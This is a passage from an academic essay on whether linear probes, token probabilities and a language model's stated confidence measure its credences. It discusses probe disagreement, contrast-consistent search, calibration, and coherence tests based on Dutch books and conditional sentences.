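| Accuracy when choosing "YES" or "NO" | 50.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
| AUROC of the margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUROC of a probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |

In these models, the probe and the token probability rank conclusions similarly, and the probe's advantage nearly disappears in the larger ones. The smallest model's token probabilities look absurd as credences mainly because their zero point is in the wrong place, and that point moves with the prompt. Without worked examples in the prompt, the best prediction of the model's answer is always "YES", whatever the probe's score. Adding examples makes the answers depend on a ranking that was already present in the token probabilities.

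This explanation doesn't cover every case. When the answers were arbitrary letters instead of "YES" and "NO", the 4-billion-parameter model's margin had an AUROC of 0.03 under one ordering of the options, so its ranking was almost perfectly reversed. On a task about short routes through a grid, the smallest model's margin had an AUROC of only 0.587, compared with 0.704 for a probe, so the probe did detect information that was largely missing from the output.

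Villuri and colleagues also show that a probe can easily seem to find hidden knowledge. A probe that used activations for the conclusions without their premises still had an AUROC of 0.817, so part of the signal was how plausible a conclusion sounded. When models wrote their own conclusions, a classifier using ten visible features, such as length and format, did at least as well as probes.

### Stated confidence against token probability

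Whether stated confidence outperforms token probability can depend heavily on the prompt used to measure token probability. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) kept each model's answer and stated confidence fixed and changed only the text before the answer when measuring its token probability. After a bare question, token probability had an average AUROC of 0.568, compared with 0.702 for stated confidence. After the prompt that had originally produced the answer, its AUROC was 0.757, and the average token probability rose from 0.149 to 0.732.

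A model's stated confidence and its token probability may be about different answers. In *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026), models chose the same option under the two prompts used to get these measures on only 73% of exam questions in African languages. On the remaining questions, the two numbers were about different options, so they could differ even if both measured the model's degrees of belief perfectly.

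But prompts that lead to different answers don't explain all of the difference. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) compared both measures on the same items and found that average stated confidence was 25 to 60 percentage points above average token probability, and 60 to 78 points above accuracy. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) reports that a probe could detect when a model was working from corrupted input, while the model's stated confidence depended mostly on whether the final output looked plausible.

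### Separate directions for accuracy and stated confidence

Miao and Ungar, in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, compared a probe for a model's accuracy with a probe for its stated confidence. They had the base version of Qwen2.5-7B attempt each question 50 times and trained the first probe to predict the share of right answers. They used ridge regression, a linear regression that penalises large weights, on activations from a prompt that did not mention confidence. An activation's position along this probe's direction had a correlation of 0.80 with the model's accuracy. They trained the second probe to predict stated confidence, using a prompt that asked the model to rate its chance of success without solving the problem. The cosine similarity between the two probes' weights was below 0.04 in every layer, so their directions were nearly perpendicular.

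Miao and Ungar conclude that the model has information about its accuracy but fails to use it when it states its confidence. Perpendicular weights are weak evidence for this, because the scores they produce can still rise and fall together. With C as the covariance matrix of the activations:

covariance of the two scores = w₁ᵀCw₂

Probes with perpendicular weights can still give correlated scores. If an activation consists of two numbers, each with a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.9, then the weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) are perpendicular but the two scores have a correlation of 0.9. We should also expect low cosines by default, because two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.016 in absolute value, and these two probes came from different prompts.

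Miao and Ungar therefore ran stronger tests. They found ten directions that predicted accuracy and removed them from the activations. A probe for stated confidence still kept 96% to 99% of its explained variance. When they instead removed ten directions for stated confidence, the accuracy probe kept 72% to 96% of its explained variance. This is good evidence that the two signals are largely separate, but they are not independent. The correlation between the best-matched combinations of the two sets of directions was between 0.23 and 0.36 in most layers and reached 0.40.

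The relation between the confidence and accuracy directions also changed with the task. This time the researchers computed the confidence direction by subtracting the average activation in low-confidence cases from the average in high-confidence cases, and they computed the accuracy direction the same way. When the model only had to rate its chance of success, the cosine between the two directions reached +0.26. When it had to rate its chance and solve the problem in one pass, the cosine fell as low as −0.63, though in a different layer. The researchers call this "reasoning contamination", but their evidence doesn't show that reasoning caused the change. The joint prompt asked for the rating before the solution, and the activations came from the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning.

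The correlation of 0.80 also does not show that the model estimates its own accuracy, since the probe may have learned to recognise hard questions. Miao and Ungar later steered each stated confidence towards the probe's estimate, which reduced Llama-3.1-8B's calibration error from 14.9 to 3.7 percentage points. The resulting agreement is useful to someone relying on the model's answers, but it is not evidence that the two measures reflect a shared state, because the steering produced it.

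### How a model produces its stated confidence

A model could work out its confidence only when asked, or it could assess each answer as it goes and retrieve the assessment later. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, tested these possibilities mainly on Gemma 3 27B. Their prompt contained a trivia question, the model's earlier answer, a line break and a request to rate the answer, in that order. Each activation depends only on the text up to that point, so the activation at the line break can't depend on the request.

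Steering at the line break changed the rating, most strongly in layers 21 to 25. Steering at the last token of the prompt worked best in layers 30 to 35, and steering at the token just after the line break had no effect. Copying the line-break activation from a low-confidence question into a high-confidence one lowered the rating, even though the question and answer in the prompt stayed the same. Copying between two high-confidence questions did not lower it.

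With a shorter prompt, blocking the last token from receiving information directly from the line break changed the rating in about 21% of cases. Blocking it from the question and answer changed about 10% of ratings, no more than a control did. The model therefore seems to store an assessment right after its answer and retrieve it when asked for a rating. The result was less clear with the longer prompt, where blocking the direct path from the line break had no effect, perhaps because the information took another route.

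The stored assessment contains information beyond the token probabilities. Six measures based on the answer's token probabilities together explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while activations at the line break explained 38%. Steering just before the answer, where the model computes the probabilities for the first answer word, also did not change the model's stated confidence.

These experiments are evidence that stated confidence has an internal source and isn't simply an imitation of confident text. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues could also decode both correctness and stated confidence at the token after the line break, but their interventions there had no effect. So a probe at that position would return informative scores from activations that the model apparently doesn't use for its rating.

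### Correctness or commitment?

What does the stored assessment measure? Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had models answer a question and rate the answer, then decide in a separate step whether to give it to a user or say "I don't know". For each measure of confidence, he computed:

gap = AUROC for predicting the decision − AUROC for predicting correctness

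In four models that answered without reasoning first, the median gap was +0.13 for stated confidence on a worded scale and +0.02 for token probabilities, which Kumaran had calibrated with temperature scaling. In four reasoning models, the median gap for stated confidence was +0.16. Their token probabilities showed no such gap either, but were a poorer measure because a reasoning model has often settled on its answer by the time researchers read the probabilities.

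A positive gap is not by itself evidence against treating stated confidence as a credence. A model could have perfectly calibrated credences, spread evenly between 0 and 1, and give its answer whenever its credence is above 0.5. Its credences would predict its decisions perfectly, with an AUROC of 1, but would predict correctness with an AUROC of only 0.83, because some likely answers are wrong. The gap would be 0.17 despite the perfect calibration.

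Kumaran addressed this problem by fitting a line that predicts stated confidence from token probability. The residual is the part of stated confidence that the line doesn't explain. If stated confidence were only a noisy estimate of correctness, and token probability captured most of the evidence about correctness, the residual should predict neither outcome. Kumaran also did the reverse, removing from token probability the part that stated confidence explains. The table gives median AUROCs over eight combinations of model and dataset.

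| What remains | Predicting correctness | Predicting the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, without the part token probability explains | 0.49 | 0.64 |
| Token probability, without the part stated confidence explains | 0.69 | 0.63 |

The residual of stated confidence predicted the decision in all eight cases, but on average it predicted correctness no better than chance. Kumaran concludes that stated confidence includes a readiness to commit to an answer, separate from the evidence that the answer is right. For factual questions, the finding hardly changed when he also controlled for difficulty, measured by how often GPT-4o answered each question correctly.

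But a mistaken part of a credence would look the same. A quiz contestant who overrates her knowledge of sport will rate her sports answers highly and stand by them, but this extra confidence won't predict which ones are right. Kumaran accepts that a badly calibrated estimate can still be confidence. The prompts may also contribute to the result, because the model saw its earlier answer when asked for a rating or a decision, while the token probability came from the original question. Kim and Kang's results show how much such a difference can matter.

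Kumaran then trained two probes on Gemma 4 31B's activation just after its answer, before it received the request for a decision. One predicted the later decision with an AUROC of 0.94, and the other predicted correctness with an AUROC of about 0.66. The cosine between their directions was −0.01. The decision probe reached an AUROC of only 0.68 at the end of the question, before the model had seen the answer options, so most of its signal did not come from the question's difficulty.

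Positions along the decision direction formed two well-separated clusters, containing 84.3% and 15.7% of the cases. These shares are close to how often the model gave its answer (84.7%) and declined (15.3%). This looks more like an all-or-nothing verdict than a graded credence. The clusters are weaker evidence than the AUROC, though, because a probe with thousands of weights can separate its own 2,000 training cases into two groups even if the activations contain only noise. Kumaran reports that the AUROC comes from held-out cases, but not whether the clusters do.

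The signal seems to affect behaviour. Kumaran took the direction for stated confidence, removed its overlap with the direction for token probability, and steered the model towards low confidence along the remainder. The model then declined more often. Steering along the part specific to token probability also changed the model's decisions, in line with *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*.

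### Hidden knowledge, unused information or different quantities?

When a probe score disagrees with a model's stated confidence, the probe may have found information in the model that the stated confidence doesn't reflect. This interpretation is most convincing when a small change to the prompt leads the model to use the same information, as adding four worked examples did for Qwen3-0.6B. In that case, though, a researcher could have found most of the information in the token probabilities without a probe. The interpretation is much weaker when the only evidence is that a classifier trained on thousands of labels predicts correctness better than the model's stated confidence does.

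Alternatively, the probe may extract information the model never uses as confidence. The clearest example is the decodable but inactive signal just after the line break. But this can't be true of all information that predicts correctness, because steering along the direction for token probability changed whether Gemma 4 gave its answer.

Overall, the results best fit the view that the measures track different, partly overlapping quantities. A correctness probe estimates the chance of a correct answer from anything that predicts it, including difficulty and the model's own judgement. Token probability measures how strongly the model favours one answer over others after a particular prompt, and the raw scores behind it show some signatures of statistical decision confidence. Stated confidence draws on the model's assessment after answering and is more closely tied to whether the model will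 stand by its answer.

Even stated confidence varies with the scale used to report it. On factual questions, GPT-4o's confidence on a scale from 0 to 100 had a rank correlation of 0.51 with its confidence on a verbal scale of ten phrases, and also 0.51 with its token probability. Across Kumaran's four models and two datasets, the correlation between the verbal rating and token probability ranged from 0.17 to 0.39. Part of what these measures share could be a credence, but the correlations are too low for any of them to replace the others.

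The weight each measure deserves depends partly on which account of credence one accepts. An interpretationist has some reason to prefer stated confidence, because it predicts the model's decisions better than its accuracy would suggest. But stated confidence might instead reflect the model's readiness to commit to an answer, which would also predict those decisions. A larger penalty for mistakes should reduce that readiness without changing the model's credence in the answer. Kumaran compared a cautious prompt with a neutral one but did not vary the penalty for a mistake.

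## Why different probes, layers and prompts give different numbers

Truth probes can disagree with one another as well as with a model's output. If two probes for the same model return 0.80 and 0.55 for the Agadir statement, checking their calibration may not settle which to use, because both may be calibrated.

### Two calibrated probes that contradict each other

Suppose a model's activation for a statement about a city and a country can contain two features. Feature x is present if the city and the country often occur together in text, and feature y is present if the city's name looks typical of the country. All four combinations are equally common.

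| Features present | Share true | Probe reading x | Probe reading y | Average of the two | Probe reading both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x and y | 90% | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| x only | 50% | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| y only | 50% | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Neither | 10% | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Among the statements with feature x, 70% are true, the average of 90% and 50%. A probe that reads only x returns 0.7 for these statements and 0.3 for the rest, so it is perfectly calibrated. A probe that reads only y is also perfectly calibrated, and both have a Brier score of 0.21. But the two probes disagree on half of the statements, where one returns 0.7 and the other returns 0.3.

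A probe that reads both features is also calibrated and has a lower Brier score, 0.17, so an outside observer should prefer it. But the model may not combine the two features. If it relies only on x when it answers questions about cities, the probe that reads only x comes closest to the model's credence, even though it predicts truth less well. We can't tell from truth labels which features the model relies on.

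### Consistency doesn't single out a probe either

Contrast-consistent search (CCS) trains a probe to give a statement and its negation scores that add up to 1. Burns and colleagues argued in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) that few features of a language model other than truth are likely to be consistent in this way.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any yes-or-no feature of a question can satisfy the CCS loss perfectly. Let h be 1 if a question has an even number of letters and 0 if it has an odd number. Now take a probe that returns h for the question followed by "Yes" and 1 − h for the question followed by "No". Its loss is:

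(h − (1 − (1 − h)))² + min(h, 1 − h)² = 0

No probe can have a lower loss, but this one only sorts questions by their number of letters. A second theorem extends the result to any probe and any target classification. The proof replaces the probe's two scores, p⁺ and p⁻, with 1 − p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ wherever the probe disagrees with the target. The new probe matches the target, and it has the same loss as the original under a version of the formula that treats high and low scores symmetrically.

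The theorems don't show that a linear probe can represent every such feature, or that training would find it. Farquhar and colleagues therefore ran experiments, many of them on Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. They randomly chose "Banana" or "Shed" to add to the end of prompts containing film reviews, then trained 50 CCS probes that differed only in their random starting weights. A substantial number of these probes identified the added word with 100% accuracy. Their accuracy on whether the review was positive fell to 50%, which is chance.

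In another experiment, the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, and the probes learned to predict her opinion instead of the review's. In a subtler version, Alice gave wrong answers about companies because she dislikes capitalism. On new texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes gave the answer Alice would give. Two simpler methods that used no labels mostly gave the correct answer, and logistic regression with labels worked well in all the experiments.

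Later work found similar problems in more realistic data. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) had methods choose between a right and a wrong solution to a mathematics problem. Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy when a character in the prompt agreed with one of the solutions, chosen at random. Extra punctuation changed most methods' accuracy by less than 5 points. On political statements, nearly every method sorted by political leaning more than by factual accuracy, even when the prompt was about accuracy. One of these methods was a probe trained with truth labels on simple number comparisons, so labels from a different kind of statement don't prevent the problem.

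But in practice, these methods tend to find whatever is prominent in the model's representations, rather than just any feature. The prominent feature may be truth, but it may also be someone's opinion. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a newer method, which searches for labels that are consistent and that a model can predict from one another. When the intended labels favoured poems that mention the sun, the method did no better than guessing.

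### Seeds, labels and types of probe

Random starting weights matter less for most supervised probes. Logistic regression with a penalty has a single best solution, so the seed should change the weights only if it affects which examples the probe learns from or if training stops early. *Encoded but Not Decoded* (2026) trained probes for syntax with three seeds in each of seven models. The standard deviation of accuracy across seeds was between 0 and 0.064, and the probes in the least stable model had accuracies of 0.60, 0.48 and 0.63. Even stable accuracy wouldn't guarantee stable scores, since the probes for x and y are equally accurate.

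Labels can also change the result. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* retrained probes after relabelling some statements as true, either statements from fiction, such as one that places Bikini Bottom in the Pacific Ocean, or statements about invented entities. It then counted how many ordinary truths the old probe had classified as true but the new one didn't, and called these "epistemic retractions". But the language model and its activations were the same before and after the relabelling. These retractions therefore measure how much a probe depends on its labels, not a change in the model's beliefs. (In a separate experiment, the statements went into the model's prompt, so its beliefs could have changed.)

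The type of probe can make a large difference too. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared a whole family of directions in three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters:

w ∝ (S + λI)⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀)

I is the identity matrix, and the other symbols are those of the mass-mean probe. A very large λ gives the uncorrected mass-mean probe, and a small one applies most of the correction for covariance. For truthfulness and sentiment, the best probes in the family had AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98, while the uncorrected ones had AUROCs of 0.60 to 0.89. The uncorrected probes perform worse, so their errors explain much of the disagreement. Researchers can sometimes check whether the type of probe affects their conclusions by repeating their analyses with several types. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* did this with three.

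### Layers, tokens and instructions

Probes from different layers can be equally good on the kind of statement they were trained on and still contradict each other on other kinds. Poulis and colleagues trained a probe at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France." Probes from layer 4 onwards were almost perfect on new statements of this kind. But on negated statements, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", probes from layers 4 to 10 ranked nearly every true statement below the false ones (an AUROC close to 0), while probes from the middle layers ranked them correctly.

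Poulis and colleagues traced the reversal to a direction that changes sign when a sentence contains "not". At layer 7, this direction explained about 38% of the truth-related variance, compared with about 10% for a direction that works for both kinds of sentence. By the middle layers, the second direction dominated. The early probes seem to read the activation before the model has computed whether the sentence is true, which makes the reversal a measurement error.

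Choosing one good layer doesn't fully solve the problem, because the best layer varies by task. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* chooses the layer where the variance between true and false statements is largest relative to the variance within each group. Poulis and colleagues found that this ratio peaks at different layers for different tasks, and that truth becomes readable at later layers for arithmetic than for simple facts. A probe at a fixed layer might therefore read the model's judgement of a sum before that judgement is complete, even if the layer is late enough for simple facts.

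The choice of token had smaller effects in these experiments. Sadeghi and Becker found that using the last token separated true from false better than max pooling, which keeps the highest value across all tokens. Poulis and colleagues got consistent results in the layers where truth directions emerge, whether the last token was a colon or a full stop.

Instructions had a larger effect. Asking the model to judge correctness could turn the truth direction almost perpendicular to the original one. Differently worded requests for a judgement led to very similar directions, so the effect depended on whether the prompt asked for a judgement at all. A probe trained on two-step arithmetic ranked statements about cities with an average AUROC of 0.96 when the prompt included such a request, but the same kind of probe transferred only weakly without one. Perhaps the model assesses very different claims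 more uniformly when it has to give a verdict.

### Roles and conversations

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, trained a probe on Gemma 3 27B's activations at the word "Yes" or "No" in answers to factual questions. When they placed the same questions after a short exchange that announced an "opposite day", the scores reversed, with wrong answers above right ones. The probe may have been tracking which answer was appropriate, so the researchers added opposite-day examples to its training data to find a direction that didn't reverse.

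The new probe's scores still reversed in longer conversations, but only for questions related to the conversation's topic. In one script, the model describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. After this conversation, false answers about chakras scored higher than true ones, while scores for general science questions stayed roughly the same. The model's own answers changed similarly, with accuracy falling from 78% to 0% on chakras but only from 99% to 95% on general facts. In a scripted debate between two copies of a model about whether they were conscious, the scores moved back and forth with the side the model was arguing. Science-fiction stories had much weaker effects.

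*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* found much smaller changes. Prompting a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to play historical figures changed its answers but hardly changed how it represented truth. On the paper's scale from 0 (false) to 1 (true), training on a character's speech added only 0.05 to the scores of falsehoods the character would have believed, but a more thorough form of character training added 0.12. Training that made a model broadly misaligned added 0.28 to the scores of falsehoods about historical evils.

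The two sets of results may be compatible. Lampinen and colleagues probed the model's own answers in conversations where it had already played a role, while the historical statements came from the user. A probe applied to the model's answer may partly measure whether the answer fits the role, even after the opposite-day correction.

If every false answer in a probe's training set follows a prompt for a dishonest persona, the probe can learn to detect the prompt rather than the falsehood. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) tests for this by placing both the truthful answer and the persona's false answer after the same persona prompt.

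### Averaging, or choosing the direction the model uses

Averaging several probes can make their predictions more accurate. In the example with x and y, the average has a Brier score of 0.19, better than either probe alone. The average is no longer calibrated, since statements with an average score of 0.7 are true 90% of the time, but recalibration fixes that. However, averaging helps to measure a credence only if the probes' errors vary around that credence. If all the probes respond to someone's opinion, the average will too. Canavan and colleagues combined 128 or 256 probes, which only partly protected against misleading features.

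When probes disagree, it is better to choose the one that measures a feature the model uses to answer. If changing feature x changes the model's answers and changing feature y doesn't, we should prefer the probe for x, even if both probes are equally well calibrated.

Sadeghi and Becker's results seem to be a problem for this approach. They compared how much different directions changed a model's preference for true answers, while holding the side effects on unrelated text constant. The direction that made the best truth probe had only 21% to 64% of the effect of μ₁ − μ₀, even though μ₁ − μ₀ made a much worse probe.

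The best direction for reading a model's confidence can differ from the best direction for steering it, even if the model has a single state of confidence. Suppose an activation has two numbers, c + n and n, where c is the model's confidence and n is unrelated noise. The best probe subtracts the second number from the first, so its weights are (1, −1). But raising the model's confidence changes only the first number, which moves the activation along (1, 0). A researcher should therefore read along (1, −1) and steer along (1, 0). Sadeghi and Becker give a general version of this argument, in which the best probe for two groups with the same covariance corresponds to a change along μ₁ − μ₀, the difference between the groups' means.

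Even so, looking for what the model uses may not produce a single direction that works in every situation. For sentiment, the best steering direction depended on the layer and the texts. Lampinen and colleagues found that steering along the same direction could have opposite effects at different points in a conversation.

### Keeping only the ranking

A more modest response is to discard the numbers and keep only their order. This removes differences that come only from the probes' scales. Some philosophers also regard comparisons, such as being more confident of rain than of snow, as more basic than numerical credences.

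But the probes for x and y also order statements differently. The x probe ranks statements with only x above those with only y, and the y probe does the reverse. The only ranking they share puts statements with both features above statements with neither, which leaves many pairs without a shared order.

We also can't use a ranking to decide what the model should do when the stakes change. Suppose it should answer only when its credence is above 0.7. Knowing that it is more confident about Lima than about Agadir isn't enough to decide whether it should answer either question.

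### Treating the spread as an imprecise credence

Another option is to keep all the numbers and treat them as an imprecise credence, which is a set of probabilities instead of a single one. A model might then have a credence of 0.3 to 0.7 in a statement with only feature x.

However, disagreement among probes doesn't show that a model's credence is imprecise, just as five bathroom scales that show different weights don't show that a person's weight is imprecise. The range also depends on which probes a researcher builds. For statements with both features, the two probes both give 0.7, which suggests a precise credence. Adding the probe that reads both features would widen the range to 0.7 to 0.9 without any change in the model.

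A range would describe the model only if it helped predict the model's behaviour. Under a cautious rule for imprecise credences, an agent buys a ticket only if every probability in its range gives the ticket an expected value above the price. An agent with a range of 0.3 to 0.7 for a claim would refuse a 40-cent ticket that pays a dollar if the claim is true, and also refuse one that pays a dollar if it is false. It would buy both at 25 cents. An agent with a precise credence of 0.5 would buy both at either price. If models refused both 40-cent tickets mainly on claims where good probes disagreed, that would be evidence that they have imprecise credences.

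### Credences in a context

Changes over a conversation are less of a problem if we attribute credences to a model in a particular context, or even in one line of reasoning, rather than to its weights. We already accept something similar for people, whose credences change from one day to the next. On this view, the reversed scores in the chakra conversation could be accurate measurements of the model's credences at that point.

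Lampinen and colleagues prefer to explain the changes as role-play, partly because replaying a script the model hadn't written had much the same effect as a real conversation. An actor playing an astrologer may represent the character's beliefs without sharing them. If the model is role-playing in this way, the probe may be measuring the character's credences. To find the model's own, a researcher would need to know whether the usual assistant is also a character. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) builds on the view that language models infer and simulate personas, and on that view the assistant could be one of them.

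Some changes of context also provide evidence. In *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) selected 995 questions that a Qwen3 model had answered correctly 30 times out of 30. When misleading context came before the questions, such as other agents agreeing on a wrong answer, accuracy fell to 33.8%. A person might reasonably lose confidence in that situation, so the drop doesn't show that the model had no credence beforehand.

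Adding irrelevant context to a question is a better test of a model's answer than repeating the question. In *Is This Your Final Answer?*, Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026) treat a model as a mixture of views, each with its own probability, instead of one coherent view. They placed neutral sentences before questions and measured how much the answers changed. On arithmetic word problems, the amount of change predicted whether an answer was right with an AUROC of 0.917, compared with 0.861 for repeating the question.

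Assigning a separate credence to each context risks making it impossible for any two measurements to conflict, because any change of wording would create a new context. To avoid this, a defender of the approach has to say in advance which changes should affect the credence. It is plausible that new evidence or a new role should, but not that a neutral sentence about tourists should.

### Are human credences any less conventional?

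A defender can also point out that human credences depend on conventions. In the example of the bets on rain and the urn, the same preferences fit a credence of 0.8 or two-thirds, depending on how much a dollar is worth on a wet day.

Two probes can differ only in scale. Suppose one returns 0.64 for a statement and another, trained with a weaker regularization penalty, returns 0.91. If both rank all statements in the same order, a researcher can make them predict the same choices by using a different threshold for each.

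The comparison fails for the probes for x and y. Suppose the model can pay 50 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if a statement is true. If the statement has only x, the first probe predicts that the model will buy the ticket, and the second predicts that it won't. If the statement has only y, the predictions are reversed. Changing the scale can't make both probes right, so the model's choices could show that at least one of them is wrong.

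### Measurement error, or no single fact?

When researchers change only the seed, the labels, the penalty or the type of probe, the model stays the same. If the resulting scores disagree, some of the probes are inaccurate, use different scales or measure something else, so the disagreement can't show that the model lacks a definite credence. The same reasoning applies to reversed scores from early layers and to probes that detect a persona prompt instead of truth.

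Disagreement between layers would be more serious if each layer's state affected the model's behaviour. Suppose a state in one layer fits a credence of 0.8 and determines which answer the model gives, while a state in another fits 0.4 and determines which bets it accepts. If the difference persisted after researchers accounted for the stakes, neither number would be the model's credence. The closest evidence so far is from Kumaran's experiments on Gemma 4, in which partly separate signals for stated confidence and token probability both affected whether the model gave its answer. But one of these signals may be a readiness to commit to an answer, which can differ from credence without conflicting with it.

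Changing the prompt can change the model's state, so a difference in scores may be real. If the new prompt adds evidence, the model's credence may have changed, and if it assigns a new role, the model may have different credences in different contexts. A difference is harder to interpret when the change to the prompt shouldn't matter, as with a rewording. Suppose a model pays 60 cents for a ticket on "Agadir is in Morocco" but refuses to pay 40 cents for the same ticket on "Morocco is the country where Agadir is located". People show small inconsistencies of this kind, and we still attribute rough credences to them. But if a model's choices often changed this much with the wording, and no probe predicted them across wordings, there would be no single degree of belief about Agadir for a probe to measure.

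## Whether probe scores obey the laws of probability

The laws of probability require equivalent sentences to have equal probabilities. Probe scores break this rule if, for example, "Agadir is in Morocco" gets 0.6 and a rewording with the same meaning gets less than 0.4. The coherence test checks whether probe scores obey laws like this one.

Suppose a probe gives 0.80 to A, "Agadir is in Morocco", and 0.90 to B, "Lima is in Peru". The laws then restrict its scores for other sentences:

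| Sentence | Law | Permitted score |
|---|---|---|
| Not A | p(not A) = 1 − p(A) | 0.20 |
| A and B | At least max(0, p(A) + p(B) − 1), at most the smaller of p(A) and p(B) | 0.70 to 0.80 |
| A or B | p(A or B) = p(A) + p(B) − p(A and B) | 0.90 to 1 |
| "Morocco is the country where Agadir is located" | Same as p(A) | 0.80 |

Under the laws of probability, if "A and B" scored 0.75, "A or B" would have to score 0.95. "Agadir is in Africa" would have to score at least 0.80, the score for A, because it is true whenever A is true.

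### A Dutch book

Suppose the probe gives 0.80 to A and 0.35 to its negation, and someone accepts these scores as fair prices for tickets that pay a dollar. She buys one of each:

| | Agadir is in Morocco | Agadir is not in Morocco |
|---|---|---|
| Ticket on A, bought for 80 cents | +20 cents | −80 cents |
| Ticket on not A, bought for 35 cents | −35 cents | +65 cents |
| Total | −15 cents | −15 cents |

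She loses 15 cents wherever Agadir is. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book. If the scores were 0.80 and 0.10, she would lose by selling both tickets, because she would collect 90 cents and pay out a dollar.

Bruno de Finetti proved that a set of prices allows a Dutch book if and only if it is incoherent. In *Revealed Rationality*, Andrews (2026) proposes using this theorem to test language models, because researchers can look for a Dutch book without knowing which claims are true. A model that is wrongly certain that Agadir is in Algeria can still pass. This is an advantage over calibration, which penalizes a score for the model's confident mistakes even if the score matches the model's credence perfectly.

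However, whoever trades at the probe's prices is the one who loses money. A model that doesn't act on the probe's scores loses nothing when they are incoherent. An outside observer who relies on the scores has her own reasons to want them coherent, so coherence alone doesn't make them the model's credences.

### Coherence from the training method

Contrast-consistent search (CCS), which trains a probe without truth labels, builds the negation law into its loss. The probe scores each question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once followed by "No", and the loss is lowest when one score is 1 and the other is 0. To stop the probe from simply detecting the last word, researchers first subtract the average "Yes" activation from each "Yes" activation, and do the same for "No".

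The method then combines the two scores into one:

score for "Yes" = ½ [p⁺ + (1 − p⁻)]

If p⁺ is 0.9 and p⁻ is 0.4, the combined score is 0.75 for "Yes" and, by the same formula, 0.25 for "No". These scores always add up to 1, whatever the probe has detected. Even Farquhar and colleagues' probe for the number of letters in a question satisfies the negation law perfectly. Coherence over negation is therefore very weak evidence that a CCS probe measures credence, since the loss rewards it and the final step guarantees it. *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* adds that many linear probes are accurate on this kind of task, and even random ones can do fairly well, so good accuracy doesn't show that CCS has found something special. Coherence over "A and B" would be better evidence, because the CCS loss doesn't reward it.

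### Coherence from accuracy

Probes trained on truth labels can also become coherent without measuring credences, because the labels are coherent. If a statement's label is 1, its negation's label is 0. When a probe's scores for both are within 0.05 of the labels, the scores add up to between 0.90 and 1.10. An accurate probe will therefore be nearly coherent on easy statements. But a probe that fails on negated sentences, as Levinstein and Herrmann's did, can give high scores to both a statement and its negation.

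Claims with middling scores are more informative, because even an ideal truth probe may well be incoherent on them. Such a probe estimates how likely a sentence is to be true given its activation, and a statement A and its negation have different activations. Suppose 80% of sentences with activations like A's are true, and 35% of sentences with activations like the negation's are true. The right estimates are then 0.80 and 0.35, which add up to 1.15 rather than 1. Similarly, two doctors who look at different scans of the same patient can both be well calibrated, even if one gives an 80% chance of a disease and the other a 35% chance of its absence.

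If the model has one credence in A and uses it for both A and its negation, a probe that reads this credence should return scores for the two sentences that add up to 1, even when the model is unsure. So if middling scores obeyed laws of probability that the training doesn't enforce, that would be evidence that the scores come from a single state. That state could still be something other than the model's credence, such as its estimate of what most people think.

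### Scores for conditional sentences

*Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) tested the coherence of probe scores in 12 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, using statements about cities, medicines and word meanings. Its main probe, sAwMIL, gives each statement calibrated scores for "true", "false" and "neither" that add up to 1.

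To measure conditional belief, or how strongly a model believes P assuming x is true, they also gave the models sentences of the form "Given x, P." and trained another three-class probe on the activations. They labelled the training sentences with a rule from three-valued logic, under which the whole sentence is "neither" if x is false and otherwise has the same label as P. They then paired each statement P that the original probe had classified as true with every other statement x that it had classified as true or neither. For Llama-3.1-70B, this produced 760,508 pairs about cities.

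Each pair has three sets of scores, for P, for x and for "Given x, P". The sets are coherent if a single probability distribution over the nine combinations of values for x and P could produce all three. Dies and colleagues prove that this is possible exactly when four conditions hold. The table shows how often Llama-3.1-70B's scores for cities violated each condition, and the average size of those violations.

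| Condition | Pairs that break it | Average excess |
|---|---|---|
| "Given x, P" is no more likely to be true than P is | 7.9% | 0.031 |
| "Given x, P" is no more likely to be false than P is | 80.5% | 0.035 |
| x is no more likely to be false than "Given x, P" is to be neither | 11.4% | 0.026 |
| "Given x, P" is no more likely to be neither than the chance that P is neither plus the chance that x is false | 88.5% | 0.047 |

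For every model and domain, at most 0.21% of pairs met all four conditions. This is partly because P is always a statement that the probe classifies as true, so its scores for "false" and "neither" are usually tiny, and the scores for "Given x, P" easily exceed them.

Dies and colleagues therefore also measured how far each pair was from coherence. They found the nearest coherent set of nine scores and took the root-mean-square change, which is the square root of the average squared change. Here is an invented example, with scores in the order true, false, neither:

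| | Probe's scores | Nearest coherent scores |
|---|---|---|
| P | 0.980, 0.010, 0.010 | 0.956, 0.025, 0.019 |
| x | 0.970, 0.010, 0.020 | 0.959, 0.032, 0.009 |
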